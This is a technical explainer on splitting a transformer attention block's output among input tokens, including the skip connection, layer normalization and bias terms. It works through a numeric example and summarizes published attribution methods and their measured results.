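# Splitting a transformer attention block's output among its input tokens, with the skip connection and layer normalization included

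## The attention block and the problem of dividing its output among tokens

A transformer is a neural network that turns text into a sequence of vectors, then rewrites those vectors layer by layer until they are useful for prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all current language models descend from it. Each layer contains a step called attention, which updates each word's vector using the vectors of other words. Attention computes a table of numbers, one for each pair of words, but this table does not reliably show which words mattered to which. Since 2020, researchers have instead written each vector that comes out of the attention part of a layer as a sum, with one term for each input word.

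### Inside one layer

Much of this research uses BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT-base, the smaller of its two main versions, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues report in *BERT* (2018). BERT cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It also adds a classification token at the front, whose final vector represents the whole input in classification tasks, and separator tokens that mark where one passage ends. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, for the token itself, its position and its passage.

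Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the vectors that enter a layer. Attention runs in several parallel copies, or heads (12 per layer in BERT-base). From each $x_j$, head $h$ computes three shorter vectors of $d_h = 64$ numbers: a query $q_j^h$, a key $k_j^h$ and a value $v_j^h$, each with its own learned matrix. To update token $i$, the head compares $i$'s query with every token's key:

$$\alpha^{h}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q^h_i\cdot k^h_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q^h_i\cdot k^h_m/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

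The number $\alpha^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight of $i$ on $j$. For a given $i$ and $h$, the weights are positive and sum to one. The head outputs the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j} v^h_j$. In BERT the sum runs over the whole input. In a decoder model such as GPT or Llama, which generates text from left to right, it runs only over token $i$ and the tokens before it.

The layer places the outputs of the heads side by side, which makes a vector of 768 numbers again, and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$. Cutting $W_O$ into one slice per head gives an equivalent and more convenient form. Apart from a constant bias,

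$$\mathrm{Attn}(x_i) = \sum_{j}\sum_{h}\alpha^{h}_{i,j}\, f^{h}(x_j), \qquad f^{h}(x) = \left(xW_V^{h} + b_V^{h}\right)W_O^{h}.$$

Here $f^h(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the output projection, called the *projected value vector*. The attention output is therefore already a sum over input tokens, and the rest of the method builds on this.

Attention's output does not replace $x_i$. A skip connection (also known as a residual connection) adds the old vector to the new one, giving $\mathrm{Attn}(x_i) + x_i$. Layer normalization then rescales a vector $y$:

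$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

where $m(y)$ and $s(y)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $y$, the learned weights $\gamma$ scale each dimension separately ($\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication), and $\beta$ is a learned bias. Multi-head attention, its skip connection and its layer normalization together make up the attention block.

The second half of the layer is a feed-forward network. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it (to 3,072 numbers in BERT-base), applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix that narrows it back to 768. It has its own skip connection and layer normalization. The network processes each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens, but it is a large part of the layer. In BERT-base, its matrices hold about twice as many parameters as those of attention.

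### Post-norm and pre-norm

The original transformer and BERT normalize after the skip connection, a layout with the name post-norm. The main alternative, pre-norm, normalizes before attention and before the feed-forward network. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out the two step by step:

| Step | Post-norm layer (BERT) | Pre-norm layer |
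|---|---|---|
| 1 | attention on $x$ | layer normalization of $x$ |
| 2 | skip connection: add $x$ | attention on the normalized vectors |
| 3 | layer normalization | skip connection: add the original $x$ |
| 4 | feed-forward network | layer normalization |
| 5 | skip connection: add the result of step 3 | feed-forward network |
| 6 | layer normalization | skip connection: add the result of step 3 |

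A pre-norm model also has one final layer normalization after the last layer, just before it makes its prediction.

The normalization was moved to make training more stable. Xiong and colleagues proved that the gradients near the output of a newly initialized post-norm model are large, so training has to start with very small steps. When they skipped this slow start, a post-norm German-to-English translation model scored 8.45 BLEU, compared with about 34 when they used it. Pre-norm models trained well without the slow start.

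The position of the normalization matters a good deal when dividing up the output. A post-norm block normalizes the sum of the attention output and the skip connection's $x_i$, so a method for splitting the block's output has to account for the normalization. In a pre-norm block, attention is computed from normalized inputs, and the skip connection adds the original $x_i$ unchanged.

Pre-norm is now the usual choice. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) lists GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA among the models that use it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces it to GPT-2. Llama and Mistral also use a simpler normalization, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. Layout is still an open question, though. Some designs mix post-norm and pre-norm layers in one network, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) analyzes a recent layout, Peri-LN, that normalizes each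 module's input and output.

### How much of the output came from token j?

Token $i$'s output vector depends on every token that $i$ can attend to. How much of it came from token $j$? An answer takes the form of a contribution score, a single number for the pair $(i,j)$, and the scores for all pairs in one layer fill a contribution matrix. (Above the first layer, "token $j$" really means the vector at position $j$, which is itself already a mixture of several tokens. Getting back to the words of the input means combining layers, for instance by multiplying their matrices together, a technique with the name rollout.)

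The size of a token's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and the length of the projected value vector that the weight multiplies. The attention weights alone are a convenient way to divide the output, since they are already computed and sum to one, but they ignore the vector's length. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.8 and token B a weight of 0.2, and their projected value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. A's weight is four times B's, but A adds a vector of length 0.08 to the sum, while B adds one of length 0.4, which is five times as long. The skip connection also adds $x_i$, which has no attention weight. If $x_i$ has length 5, it is much longer than either vector.

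The numbers in that example are invented, but the pattern is common in real models. Decoder models tend to put a lot of attention on the first token of the input, whatever it is. Tokens like this are called attention sinks. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vector at the sink position was 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones in the same head. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured the effect on the output in vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Where every layer uses full attention, the sinks among the image tokens took between 29% and 77% of the attention inside the image, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the full output vector. Removing it barely changed the output's direction.

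The same study found an exception in Gemma-4, where some layers let tokens attend only within a sliding window. The image sinks in those layers have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the output, and removing them sharply changes the output vector's direction. Discounting the sinks and otherwise relying on attention weights is therefore not enough, because the weights look alike in both kinds of model and one can tell them apart only by examining the vectors.

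### The 2020 measure: length of the weighted vector

The obvious repair is to measure the vectors that attention actually adds up. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed exactly this. For a single head, their score for token $j$ is the length (the ordinary Euclidean norm) of the weighted, projected value vector, $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\|$. For all heads together, they add token $j$'s vectors across the heads before taking the length:

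$$\Big\|\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j)\Big\|$$

Adding first matters, because two heads can send opposing vectors from the same token, and these partly cancel.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and first checked whether the lengths $\|f(x)\|$ vary enough to be worth including. They found that they do, with a standard deviation within a head that averages 22% of the mean. Earlier work had found that BERT puts very large attention weights on separator tokens but, puzzlingly, that altering those weights hardly changes its predictions. For these tokens, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69. When the weight is high, the vector tends to be short, so the product stays small. The correlation was −0.34 for classification tokens, −0.25 for commas and periods, and close to zero (−0.06) for everything else. The systematic cancellation is therefore limited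 to a few special tokens and punctuation marks, but those are the tokens with the largest weights.

Rarer words also tend to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between vector length and frequency rank), while attention weights show almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than less attention.

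A second experiment, on a German-to-English translation model, paired each English word with the German word that scored highest and compared the pairs with a human-made alignment. In the better setup, the error rate averaged over all layers fell from 68.5 with attention weights to 60.4 with vector lengths. In the best layer, it fell from 29.8 to 25.0. The average is firmer evidence because the best-layer gain is not much larger than the spread between training runs of the weight-based method (a standard deviation of 3.7). Two dedicated word-alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0.

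The 2020 measure covers only multi-head attention. It leaves out the vector carried by the skip connection and the effect of the layer normalization that follows. Omitting the skip connection makes a very large difference. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) computed a context-mixing ratio, which is the length of the summed vectors from all other tokens divided by that length plus the length of the token's own vector. With attention alone, the ratio in BERT-base averaged 85%. Once they counted the skip connection as part of the token's own vector, it fell to 22%. The lower figure suggests that the layer mostly preserves each token's existing representation, rather than rebuilding it from context as the higher figure suggests.

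Length also ignores direction, so a vector that points away from the output counts as much as an equally long one that points along it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, score each token by how far its weighted vector extends in the direction of the attention output, so a token whose vector points against the output gets a negative score. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token, attention weight times length accounted for 58% of the variance in this score, and attention weight times alignment with the output accounted for 83%. These figures show that counting direction would change the scores a lot, but they can't establish whether direction should count, because the score includes it by definition.

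### Gradients and deletion tests

Evaluating contribution scores requires a baseline and a test on which the scores could do worse than that baseline. The usual baselines are gradient methods, which treat the model as a function $F$ from input numbers to a prediction and measure how the prediction changes with each input number.

In a linear model, a coefficient times its input is exactly what that input adds to the result. Gradient times input applies this idea to networks by using the gradient as the coefficient, but it can fail badly where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input attributes none of the output to $x$, even though only $x$ could have raised it.

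Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x) = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + t(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_k}\,dt$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to the full change, $F(x) - F(x')$.

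In text, each token is a vector of hundreds of numbers, and the method scores each number separately. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, combine these scores into one per token by taking either the length of the vector of scores or the mean of its entries. With the length, at least, the scores lose their signs and no longer add up to the change in the output. For the baseline, they replace every word with BERT's mask token.

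Researchers mostly choose between methods using deletion tests, which aim to measure faithfulness, meaning how well the scores reflect what the model relied on rather than what a human reader would find sensible. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined the two standard measures in *ERASER*. Let $m(x)$ be the probability the model gives its predicted class on input $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens a method ranks highest.

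- **Comprehensiveness** is $m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$, the drop in probability after deleting the top-ranked tokens. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency** is $m(x) - m(r)$, the drop when only the top-ranked tokens remain. Lower is better.

To avoid depending on one cutoff, they average over several, deleting or keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They use a random ranking as the baseline. On movie reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, random rankings scored 0.058 on comprehensiveness and attention weights scored 0.129. The best method they tried, LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs, scored 0.187. Attention weights therefore carry some information about what the model uses, but less than other methods extract.

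A weakness of these tests is that a text with a fifth of its tokens missing is an unusual input for a model. Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out for images that the prediction may fall because the damaged input is unlike anything in the model's training data, rather than because the deleted part was important.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone used a variant that leaves the text intact. They set the projected value vectors of selected tokens to zero inside each layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Across four decoder models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, raw attention weights gave the least faithful ranking. Multiplying the weights by vector length made the ranking more faithful, and the score that includes direction gave the most faithful one. Attention weights came last even though the comparison exempted attention sinks, the tokens for which these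 weights are most misleading.

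## The exact decomposition, step by step

The 2020 measure covers only the output of attention. Extending it to the whole attention block means carrying each token's vector through the skip connection and layer normalization while tracking which vector belongs to which token. Kobayashi and colleagues showed in 2021 how to do this exactly for the post-norm layout that BERT uses. The derivation only rearranges sums and uses one property of the mean.

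### From heads to tokens

The attention output is already a sum of weighted, projected value vectors over heads and tokens, plus a learned constant vector, the output bias $b_O$. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so one can add up the heads first, separately for each token:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x_i) = \sum_j a_{i,j} + b_O, \qquad a_{i,j} = \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j).$$

The vector $a_{i,j}$ collects everything that all the heads took from token $j$. Its length is the 2020 measure.

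Next, the skip connection adds $x_i$, the vector that entered the block at position $i$. It came from that position and no other, so it goes into token $i$'s own term. Write $y$ for the vector that layer normalization receives and $y_j$ for token $j$'s part of it:

$$y = \sum_j y_j + b_O, \qquad y_j = \begin{cases} a_{i,j} & \text{if } j \neq i\\ a_{i,i} + x_i & \text{if } j = i\end{cases}$$

Token $i$ therefore contributes to its own output through both its attention to itself and the skip connection. The formula adds these two vectors before any measurement, so they partly cancel if they point in opposite directions.

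### Distributing layer normalization

Layer normalization looks harder to split. It divides by a standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. The way around this is to leave the standard deviation whole and split only the mean. The mean is linear, which is to say that the mean of a sum of vectors equals the sum of their means: $m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$. So

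$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{LN}(y) &= \frac{\sum_j y_j + b_O - m\big(\sum_j y_j + b_O\big)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma + \beta\\ &= \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma \;+\; \frac{b_O - m(b_O)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma \;+\; \beta .\end{aligned}$$

Kobayashi and colleagues call this the "distributive law" of layer normalization. It becomes easier to read with a shorthand for the repeated operation:

$$g_y(v) = \frac{v - m(v)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma .$$

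The output of the attention block for token $i$, written $\tilde{x}_i$, is then

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j T_{i,j} + g_y(b_O) + \beta, \qquad T_{i,j} = g_y(y_j).$$

The vector $T_{i,j}$ is token $j$'s summand. Every step above is an equality, so the summands and the two bias terms add up to exactly the vector the model computes.

The subscript in $g_y$ is a reminder that the divisor comes from the whole sum $y$, whichever part is going through the function. Dividing each part by its own standard deviation would not work. Before the learned weights, every part would come out with the same length, $\sqrt{d}$ for vectors of $d$ numbers, however small it was to begin with, and the parts would no longer add up to the output. (In practice the standard deviation also includes a small constant that prevents division by zero. The same number still divides every term, so the equality holds.)

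Ferrando and colleagues write the same step with matrices. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix $C$, which for vectors of four numbers is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac34 & -\tfrac14 & -\tfrac14 & -\tfrac14\\ -\tfrac14 & \tfrac34 & -\tfrac14 & -\tfrac14\\ -\tfrac14 & -\tfrac14 & \tfrac34 & -\tfrac14\\ -\tfrac14 & -\tfrac14 & -\tfrac14 & \tfrac34\end{pmatrix},$$

and scaling by the learned weights is multiplication by a matrix $\Gamma$ with $\gamma$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This form makes it easy to see how little of the calculation depends on the text. Leaving the value bias aside for the moment, another token's summand is

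$$T_{i,j} = \frac{1}{s(y)}\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\; x_j M^h, \qquad M^h = W_V^h W_O^h\, C\,\Gamma \qquad (j \neq i).$$

Each head has one matrix $M^h$, which is fixed after training. Apart from $x_j$, only the attention weights and $s(y)$ change from text to text. The weights and $s(y)$ depend on all the tokens, but the formula takes them as given numbers.

The Wikipedia passages in the BERT experiments average 122 tokens. For a passage of that length, the decomposition produces $122 \times 122 = 14{,}884$ summands in each layer, each a 768-entry vector in BERT-base. That is too much to read directly, so every method in this line of research reduces each summand to a single score.

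### A worked example

Take three tokens and vectors of four numbers, and compute the output for token 1. Let all the learned weights be 1 and all the biases 0. The skip connection carries $x_1 = (2, 1, -2, -1)$, and attention contributes these vectors:

- from token 1: $(0,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$
- from token 2: $(2,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0)$
- from token 3: $(-1,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0.5)$

Token 1's own part is its attention vector plus the skip vector, $(2, 1.5, -2, -1.5)$. All the parts sum to $y = (3, 3, -1, -1)$, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Layer normalization therefore outputs $(1, 1, -1, -1)$.

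Each summand is a part minus its own mean, divided by the shared standard deviation of 2. The last two columns give the length of each token's vector as a percentage of the sum of the three lengths, before and after normalization.

| | Part of $y$ | Its mean | Summand | Share of length before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (2, 1.5, −2, −1.5) | 0 | (1, 0.75, −1, −0.75) | 49% | 57% |
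| Token 2 | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5) | 34% | 23% |
| Token 3 | (−1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0 | (−0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25) | 17% | 20% |
| Sum | (3, 3, −1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | | |

The summands add up to the output, but token 2's share has dropped from 34% to 23%. The drop comes entirely from removing the mean, since dividing by 2 shrinks all three vectors by the same factor and leaves their shares unchanged.

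Subtracting the mean removes the part of a vector that lies along the direction $(1,1,1,1)$. Token 2's vector is the sum of $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,0,0,-1)$. The first piece raises every entry of $y$ by the same amount, so normalization removes it and only the second piece reaches the output. The vectors for tokens 1 and 3 already have a mean of zero, so subtracting the mean leaves them unchanged.

The learned weights can also change the shares. If the weight on the first dimension were 3 instead of 1, token 3's share would rise from 20% to 24%, because most of its vector lies in that dimension.

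The example exaggerates how much subtracting the mean matters in a real model. Subtracting the mean removes the all-ones direction, which is one of four dimensions in the example but one of 768 in BERT-base. There, a vector with no particular tendency to lie along that direction would lose about 0.1% of its squared length. This fits the suggestion by Kobayashi and colleagues that the learned weights explain why normalization in BERT favors the skip connection over attention. However, they inferred this from comparing results with and without layer normalization as a whole, and did not separate the effect of the weights from that of subtracting the mean.

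### Where the biases go

The value bias $b_V^h$ in each head, the output bias $b_O$ and the normalization bias $\beta$ are learned constants that do not belong to any token. A method can leave them out, keep them as separate terms, or divide them among the tokens.

The 2021 formula of Kobayashi and colleagues keeps the value bias inside each token's term, because $f^h(x_j) = (x_j W_V^h + b_V^h)W_O^h$ contains it. Token $j$'s term therefore includes the constant vector $b_V^h W_O^h$, scaled by the token's attention weight. They set $\beta$ aside because it belongs neither to the token's own contribution nor to its context. Their formula omits the output bias, which BERT has, so for BERT the equality needs the extra term $g_y(b_O)$ given above.

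Keeping the value bias inside $f(x)$ means a token can score well for content it didn't supply. Even a token whose vector $x_j$ was all zeros would contribute $\alpha^h_{i,j}\, b_V^h W_O^h$. The bias can also make a vector shorter, if it points against $x_j W_V^h$. In BERT, short $f(x)$ vectors offset the large attention to separator tokens. These vectors include the bias, so part of that offset could come from it. The published correlations don't show whether it does.

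There is no need to keep it inside, however. The attention weights of a head sum to one, so

$$\sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j}\, b_V^h W_O^h = b_V^h W_O^h ,$$

and the total is the same vector whatever the head attends to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, changed their own earlier convention on these lines. They take the value bias out of the token terms and combine it with the output bias in one vector, $b_V W_O + b_O$.

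ALTI, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, gives the output bias its own term, which passes through layer normalization like the others, and adds $\beta$ separately. Ferrando and colleagues omit the value bias from their formulas for simplicity. Within a layer, the output-bias term always points in the same direction, but its length varies between output tokens because it is divided by $s(y)$, so only $\beta$ is the same for every token.

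Setting the biases aside works well enough for comparing tokens within one layer. It becomes awkward for anyone who wants the token contributions to add up to the model's final prediction. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, wanted exactly that, so they divide each bias among the tokens. Suppose $z_k$ is token $k$'s vector before the bias $b$ comes in. Their rule, AbsDot (short for absolute dot product), gives token $k$ the fraction

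$$\omega_k = \frac{|b\cdot z_k|}{\sum_l |b\cdot z_l|}$$

of the bias, so its vector becomes $z_k + \omega_k b$. The fractions sum to one, so the parts again reproduce the full output.

Add a normalization bias of $\beta = (0.4, 0, 0, 0)$ to the worked example. The output becomes $(1.4, 1, -1, -1)$. The dot products of $\beta$ with the three summands are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2. Ignoring the signs, token 1 gets half of the bias and the others a quarter each:

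$$(1.2,\ 0.75,\ -1,\ -0.75), \qquad (0.6,\ 0,\ 0,\ -0.5), \qquad (-0.4,\ 0.25,\ 0,\ 0.25).$$

These add up to the new output. Only token 3's summand points against the bias. The absolute value still gives it as large a fraction as token 2, and the addition shortens its vector from 0.61 to 0.53.

Modarressi and colleagues reason that a bias most affects vectors that are long and closely aligned with it. They considered using the angle alone, but then a near-zero vector, such as one from a padding token, could receive a large share of the bias. They acknowledge that other rules are possible and say that preliminary results supported this one. Any fractions that sum to one will reproduce the output, so algebra alone doesn't determine the rule.

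Their tests give only weak grounds for choosing, too. They masked the tokens that the full DecompX method ranked highest and recorded the average fall in the predicted class's probability, where a larger fall is better. They then repeated this without the biases:

| Dataset | Biases shared out | Biases left out |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (movie reviews) | 0.627 | 0.635 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.703 | 0.705 |
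| QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) | 0.453 | 0.437 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.612 | 0.615 |

Sharing out the biases made the result slightly worse on three datasets and slightly better on one. The test never masks special tokens such as separators, so it can't measure one reported benefit, which is that including the biases corrects the excessive importance the method otherwise gives those tokens. The clearer gain is that the scores are easier to interpret. With the biases included, the contributions add up to the model's score for a class, so zero has a definite meaning and the sign shows whether a token counted for or against that class.

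The published conventions compare as follows:

| Method | Value bias | Output bias | Normalization bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021 | inside each token's term | absent from the formula | set aside |
| ALTI, by Ferrando and colleagues | omitted for simplicity | separate term | separate term |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023 | joined with the output bias | separate term | separate term |
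| DecompX, by Modarressi and colleagues | joined with the output bias | shared out by AbsDot | shared out by AbsDot |

### Splitting by component instead of by token

The same algebra can answer a different question, namely which parts of the network produced a vector. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, write the vector of a token at position $t$ as

$$e_t = i_t + h_t + f_t + c_t .$$

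Here $i_t$ comes from the token's starting vector, $h_t$ from attention in all the layers so far, $f_t$ from all the feed-forward networks and $c_t$ from all the biases. Each layer normalization multiplies every existing term by its learned weights and divides it by the standard deviation of the vector's entries. The skip connections keep the terms in the sum, and each new attention or feed-forward step adds to one of them. In a check against the vectors that BERT actually outputs, the entries of the sum agreed to within $10^{-7}$.

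They also treat the mean differently. Instead of subtracting each part's own mean, they put the whole subtraction into the bias term. In the worked example, the output then splits into

- input: $(1,\ 0.5,\ -1,\ -0.5)$
- attention: $(0.5,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ 0)$
- bias term: $(-0.5,\ -0.5,\ -0.5,\ -0.5)$

These also add up to $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The attention vector sums the contributions of all three tokens, so we cannot recover token 2's contribution from it.

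If we used their treatment of the mean in a split by token, token 2's vector would be $(1, 0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and its share of the token vectors' length would stay at 34%. That split is just as valid arithmetically as the one that gives 23%, but there is a good argument for the lower number. The two versions of token 2's vector differ by a piece that normalization removes. The 34% version counts that piece for token 2, then cancels it in a term that isn't assigned to any token.

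To measure how much each component matters, Mickus and colleagues use

$$\mu(e_t, u) = \frac{e_t\cdot u}{\|e_t\|^2},$$

where $u$ is one of the four terms. This takes account of direction as well as length, and the four values always sum to one. In the example it gives 0.75 for the input, 0.25 for attention and 0 for the bias term.

They ran BERT-base on 10,000 sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings. The input term dominates at first and shrinks to 0.045 by the last layer. The attention term averages no more than 0.3 in any layer, while the feed-forward term is at 0.4 or above in most of them. They point out that some of that gap may be an artifact, because the feed-forward network comes last in each layer, so its output passes through one fewer normalization than the attention output and is rescaled less.

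The bias term makes up as much as 23% of the final vector. Mickus and colleagues had BERT predict hidden tokens from different combinations of the four terms. With BERT's own output layer, the full vector gave 57.3% accuracy, and removing the bias term cut this to 32.5%. When they trained a new output layer for each combination, accuracy was 55.7% with the bias term and 55.5% without it. So the bias term seems to carry hardly any information about the text, and removing it lowered accuracy in the first test because BERT's output layer had adapted to vectors that include it. On this evidence, leaving the biases out of a comparison between tokens is reasonable, but a calculation that has to end at the model's actual prediction must include them.

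A component's importance also depends on the task. With newly trained output layers, the feed-forward term alone predicted hidden tokens better than the attention term alone (53.8% against 49.3%). The attention term was better at identifying which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses, scoring 66.7% against 64.6% for the feed-forward term and 66.0% for the full vector.

The feed-forward term is the only term the algebra can't break down further, because the network contains a nonlinear function. An exact split by token that uses only these linear steps therefore has to stop at the end of the attention block. Mickus and colleagues tested whether BERT's feed-forward networks are nearly linear anyway by fitting the best linear map from each network's inputs to its outputs. The fit left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

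A later study, *Why bother with geometry?* (Mickus and Vázquez, 2023), raises doubts about how far findings from such splits carry over from one model to another. Mickus and Vázquez trained six translation models. Three translated Russian into English and differed only in their random starting values. The other three translated larger groups of languages into English. They applied a split by component and a coarse split by token. The token split separates only the source text, the translation so far and the biases, and it relies on a linear approximation of the feed-forward networks.

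For the split by token, no comparison found the three Russian models significantly more similar to each other than to the rest, as one would expect them to be (p-values ranged from 0.22 to 0.50). The split by component did better, but its results also varied between runs. For example, the correlation between changes in the bias term's direction and changes in translation quality was about 0.10 in one Russian model and 0.41 in another.

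The decomposition is exact for any set of weights, but a pattern in one trained model may not hold for models of that kind in general. The severity of this problem probably depends on what one measures. Kobayashi and colleagues computed the context-mixing ratio, with layer normalization included, for 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starts. The average was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points between versions.

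## Scoring by vector length: the measure of Kobayashi and colleagues

When the attention block's output is written as a sum of one vector per input token, the simplest way to turn each vector into a number is to take its length. Kobayashi and colleagues did this in 2021, extending their earlier measure from attention to the whole block. Token $j$'s contribution score for output token $i$ is the Euclidean norm of its summand, $\|T_{i,j}\|$.

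In the worked example, the three summands have lengths 1.77, 0.71 and 0.61. These add up to 3.09, although the output vector $(1,1,-1,-1)$ has length 2. The lengths of vectors add up to the length of their sum only when all the vectors point the same way, so the scores are not fractions of the output. Tokens 2 and 3 together account for 43% of the 3.09.

The context-mixing ratio describes how much a block draws on context overall. In symbols, it is

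$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j\neq i} T_{i,j}\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j\neq i} T_{i,j}\big\| + \|T_{i,i}\|}$$

The numerator is the length of the sum of all the other tokens' summands. The length of the token's own summand $T_{i,i}$, which includes the skip connection, represents what the block preserves. In the example, the summands of tokens 2 and 3 sum to $(0, 0.25, 0, -0.25)$, which has length 0.35. The ratio is $0.35/(0.35+1.77)$, or 17%.

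### Cancellation between summands

For the same three vectors, the contribution of context is therefore 43% if we measure lengths before adding and 17% if we measure after. The results differ because the summands of tokens 2 and 3 point in nearly opposite directions, at an angle of 150 degrees, and mostly cancel. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the ratio measured after adding can never exceed the other tokens' share of total length.

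This affects how to read a contribution map, which is a contribution matrix drawn as a grid of shaded cells. Suppose a passage has 122 tokens, and the 121 summands from other tokens all have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. Their sum has length $\sqrt{121} = 11$. For a ratio of 18.8%, the average in BERT-base, the token's own summand must have a length of about 47.5. Its cell on the diagonal is then so much darker than the others that the row looks like a single dark square. Yet the other cells together account for 121 of the 168.5 units of length, or 72%. If the summands from other tokens instead point slightly the same way, with a cosine of 0.2 between each pair, their sum has length 55, and the same ratio corresponds to a 34% share for the other cells.

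So neither how a map looks nor the total of its off-diagonal cells gives the ratio. The total includes everything the other tokens contributed, even the parts that cancelled, whereas the ratio compares what remained after cancellation with what the block preserved. The maps that Kobayashi and colleagues drew with the skip connection and normalization included were almost diagonal. A low ratio would lead one to expect this, but in a long passage many faint off-diagonal cells can add up to a large total length.

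Measurements in a decoder model suggest that cancellation is common. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the cosine between a projected value vector and the attention output averages 0.012, with values on both sides of zero. Many vectors therefore point partly against the output they help to form. Ferrando and colleagues designed ALTI around a different score because a vector's length doesn't show whether it adds to the output or cancels part of it.

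The cancellation also follows a regular pattern. The value vectors of ordinary tokens point weakly in the same direction (a cosine of about 0.2), while the vector of the first token, the attention sink, points weakly against them (about −0.2). Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that as the sink receives more of a head's attention, the head's output reaches its minimum length before the sink has all of it, at a point where the sink's vector offsets part of what the remaining tokens contribute. If the sink's vector were merely short, the output would keep getting shorter until the sink had all the attention.

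### The ratio in 32 models

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the ratio in 32 masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. These were BERT in sizes from 2 to 24 layers, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starts, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a close relative that drops BERT's second training task, judging whether one passage follows another. The main results come from 992 Wikipedia sequences, each a pair of consecutive paragraphs with about 12% of the tokens masked.

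They computed the ratio in five ways, adding more of the attention block each time:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the skip connection fixed at half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, attention and skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, attention, skip connection and layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

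The third row follows a convention of Abnar and Zuidema, who introduced rollout in 2020. They accounted for the skip connection by averaging the attention matrix with an identity matrix, which assumes that attention and the skip connection have equal weight. The result is therefore always half of the first row and can never exceed 50%. The figure based on measured vector lengths is less than half of what this convention implies.

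The average ratio in BERT-base is also low on movie reviews, news and a mixed set of sentence pairs, at 18.3% to 18.6%, even though those texts are much shorter than the Wikipedia passages (21 to 39 tokens on average, against 122). The ratio varies far more between individual tokens, from 1.3% to 61.3% on Wikipedia, so for some tokens in some layers context outweighs the token's own vector.

### Why the ratio is so low

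The skip connection adds the attention output to the input without weighting either one. If the two had similar lengths, the ratio would be near 50%. A ratio of 22.3% means the vector from context is about 0.29 times as long as the token's own. Kobayashi and colleagues propose that attention shortens vectors in two ways, and that layer normalization then favors the skip connection.

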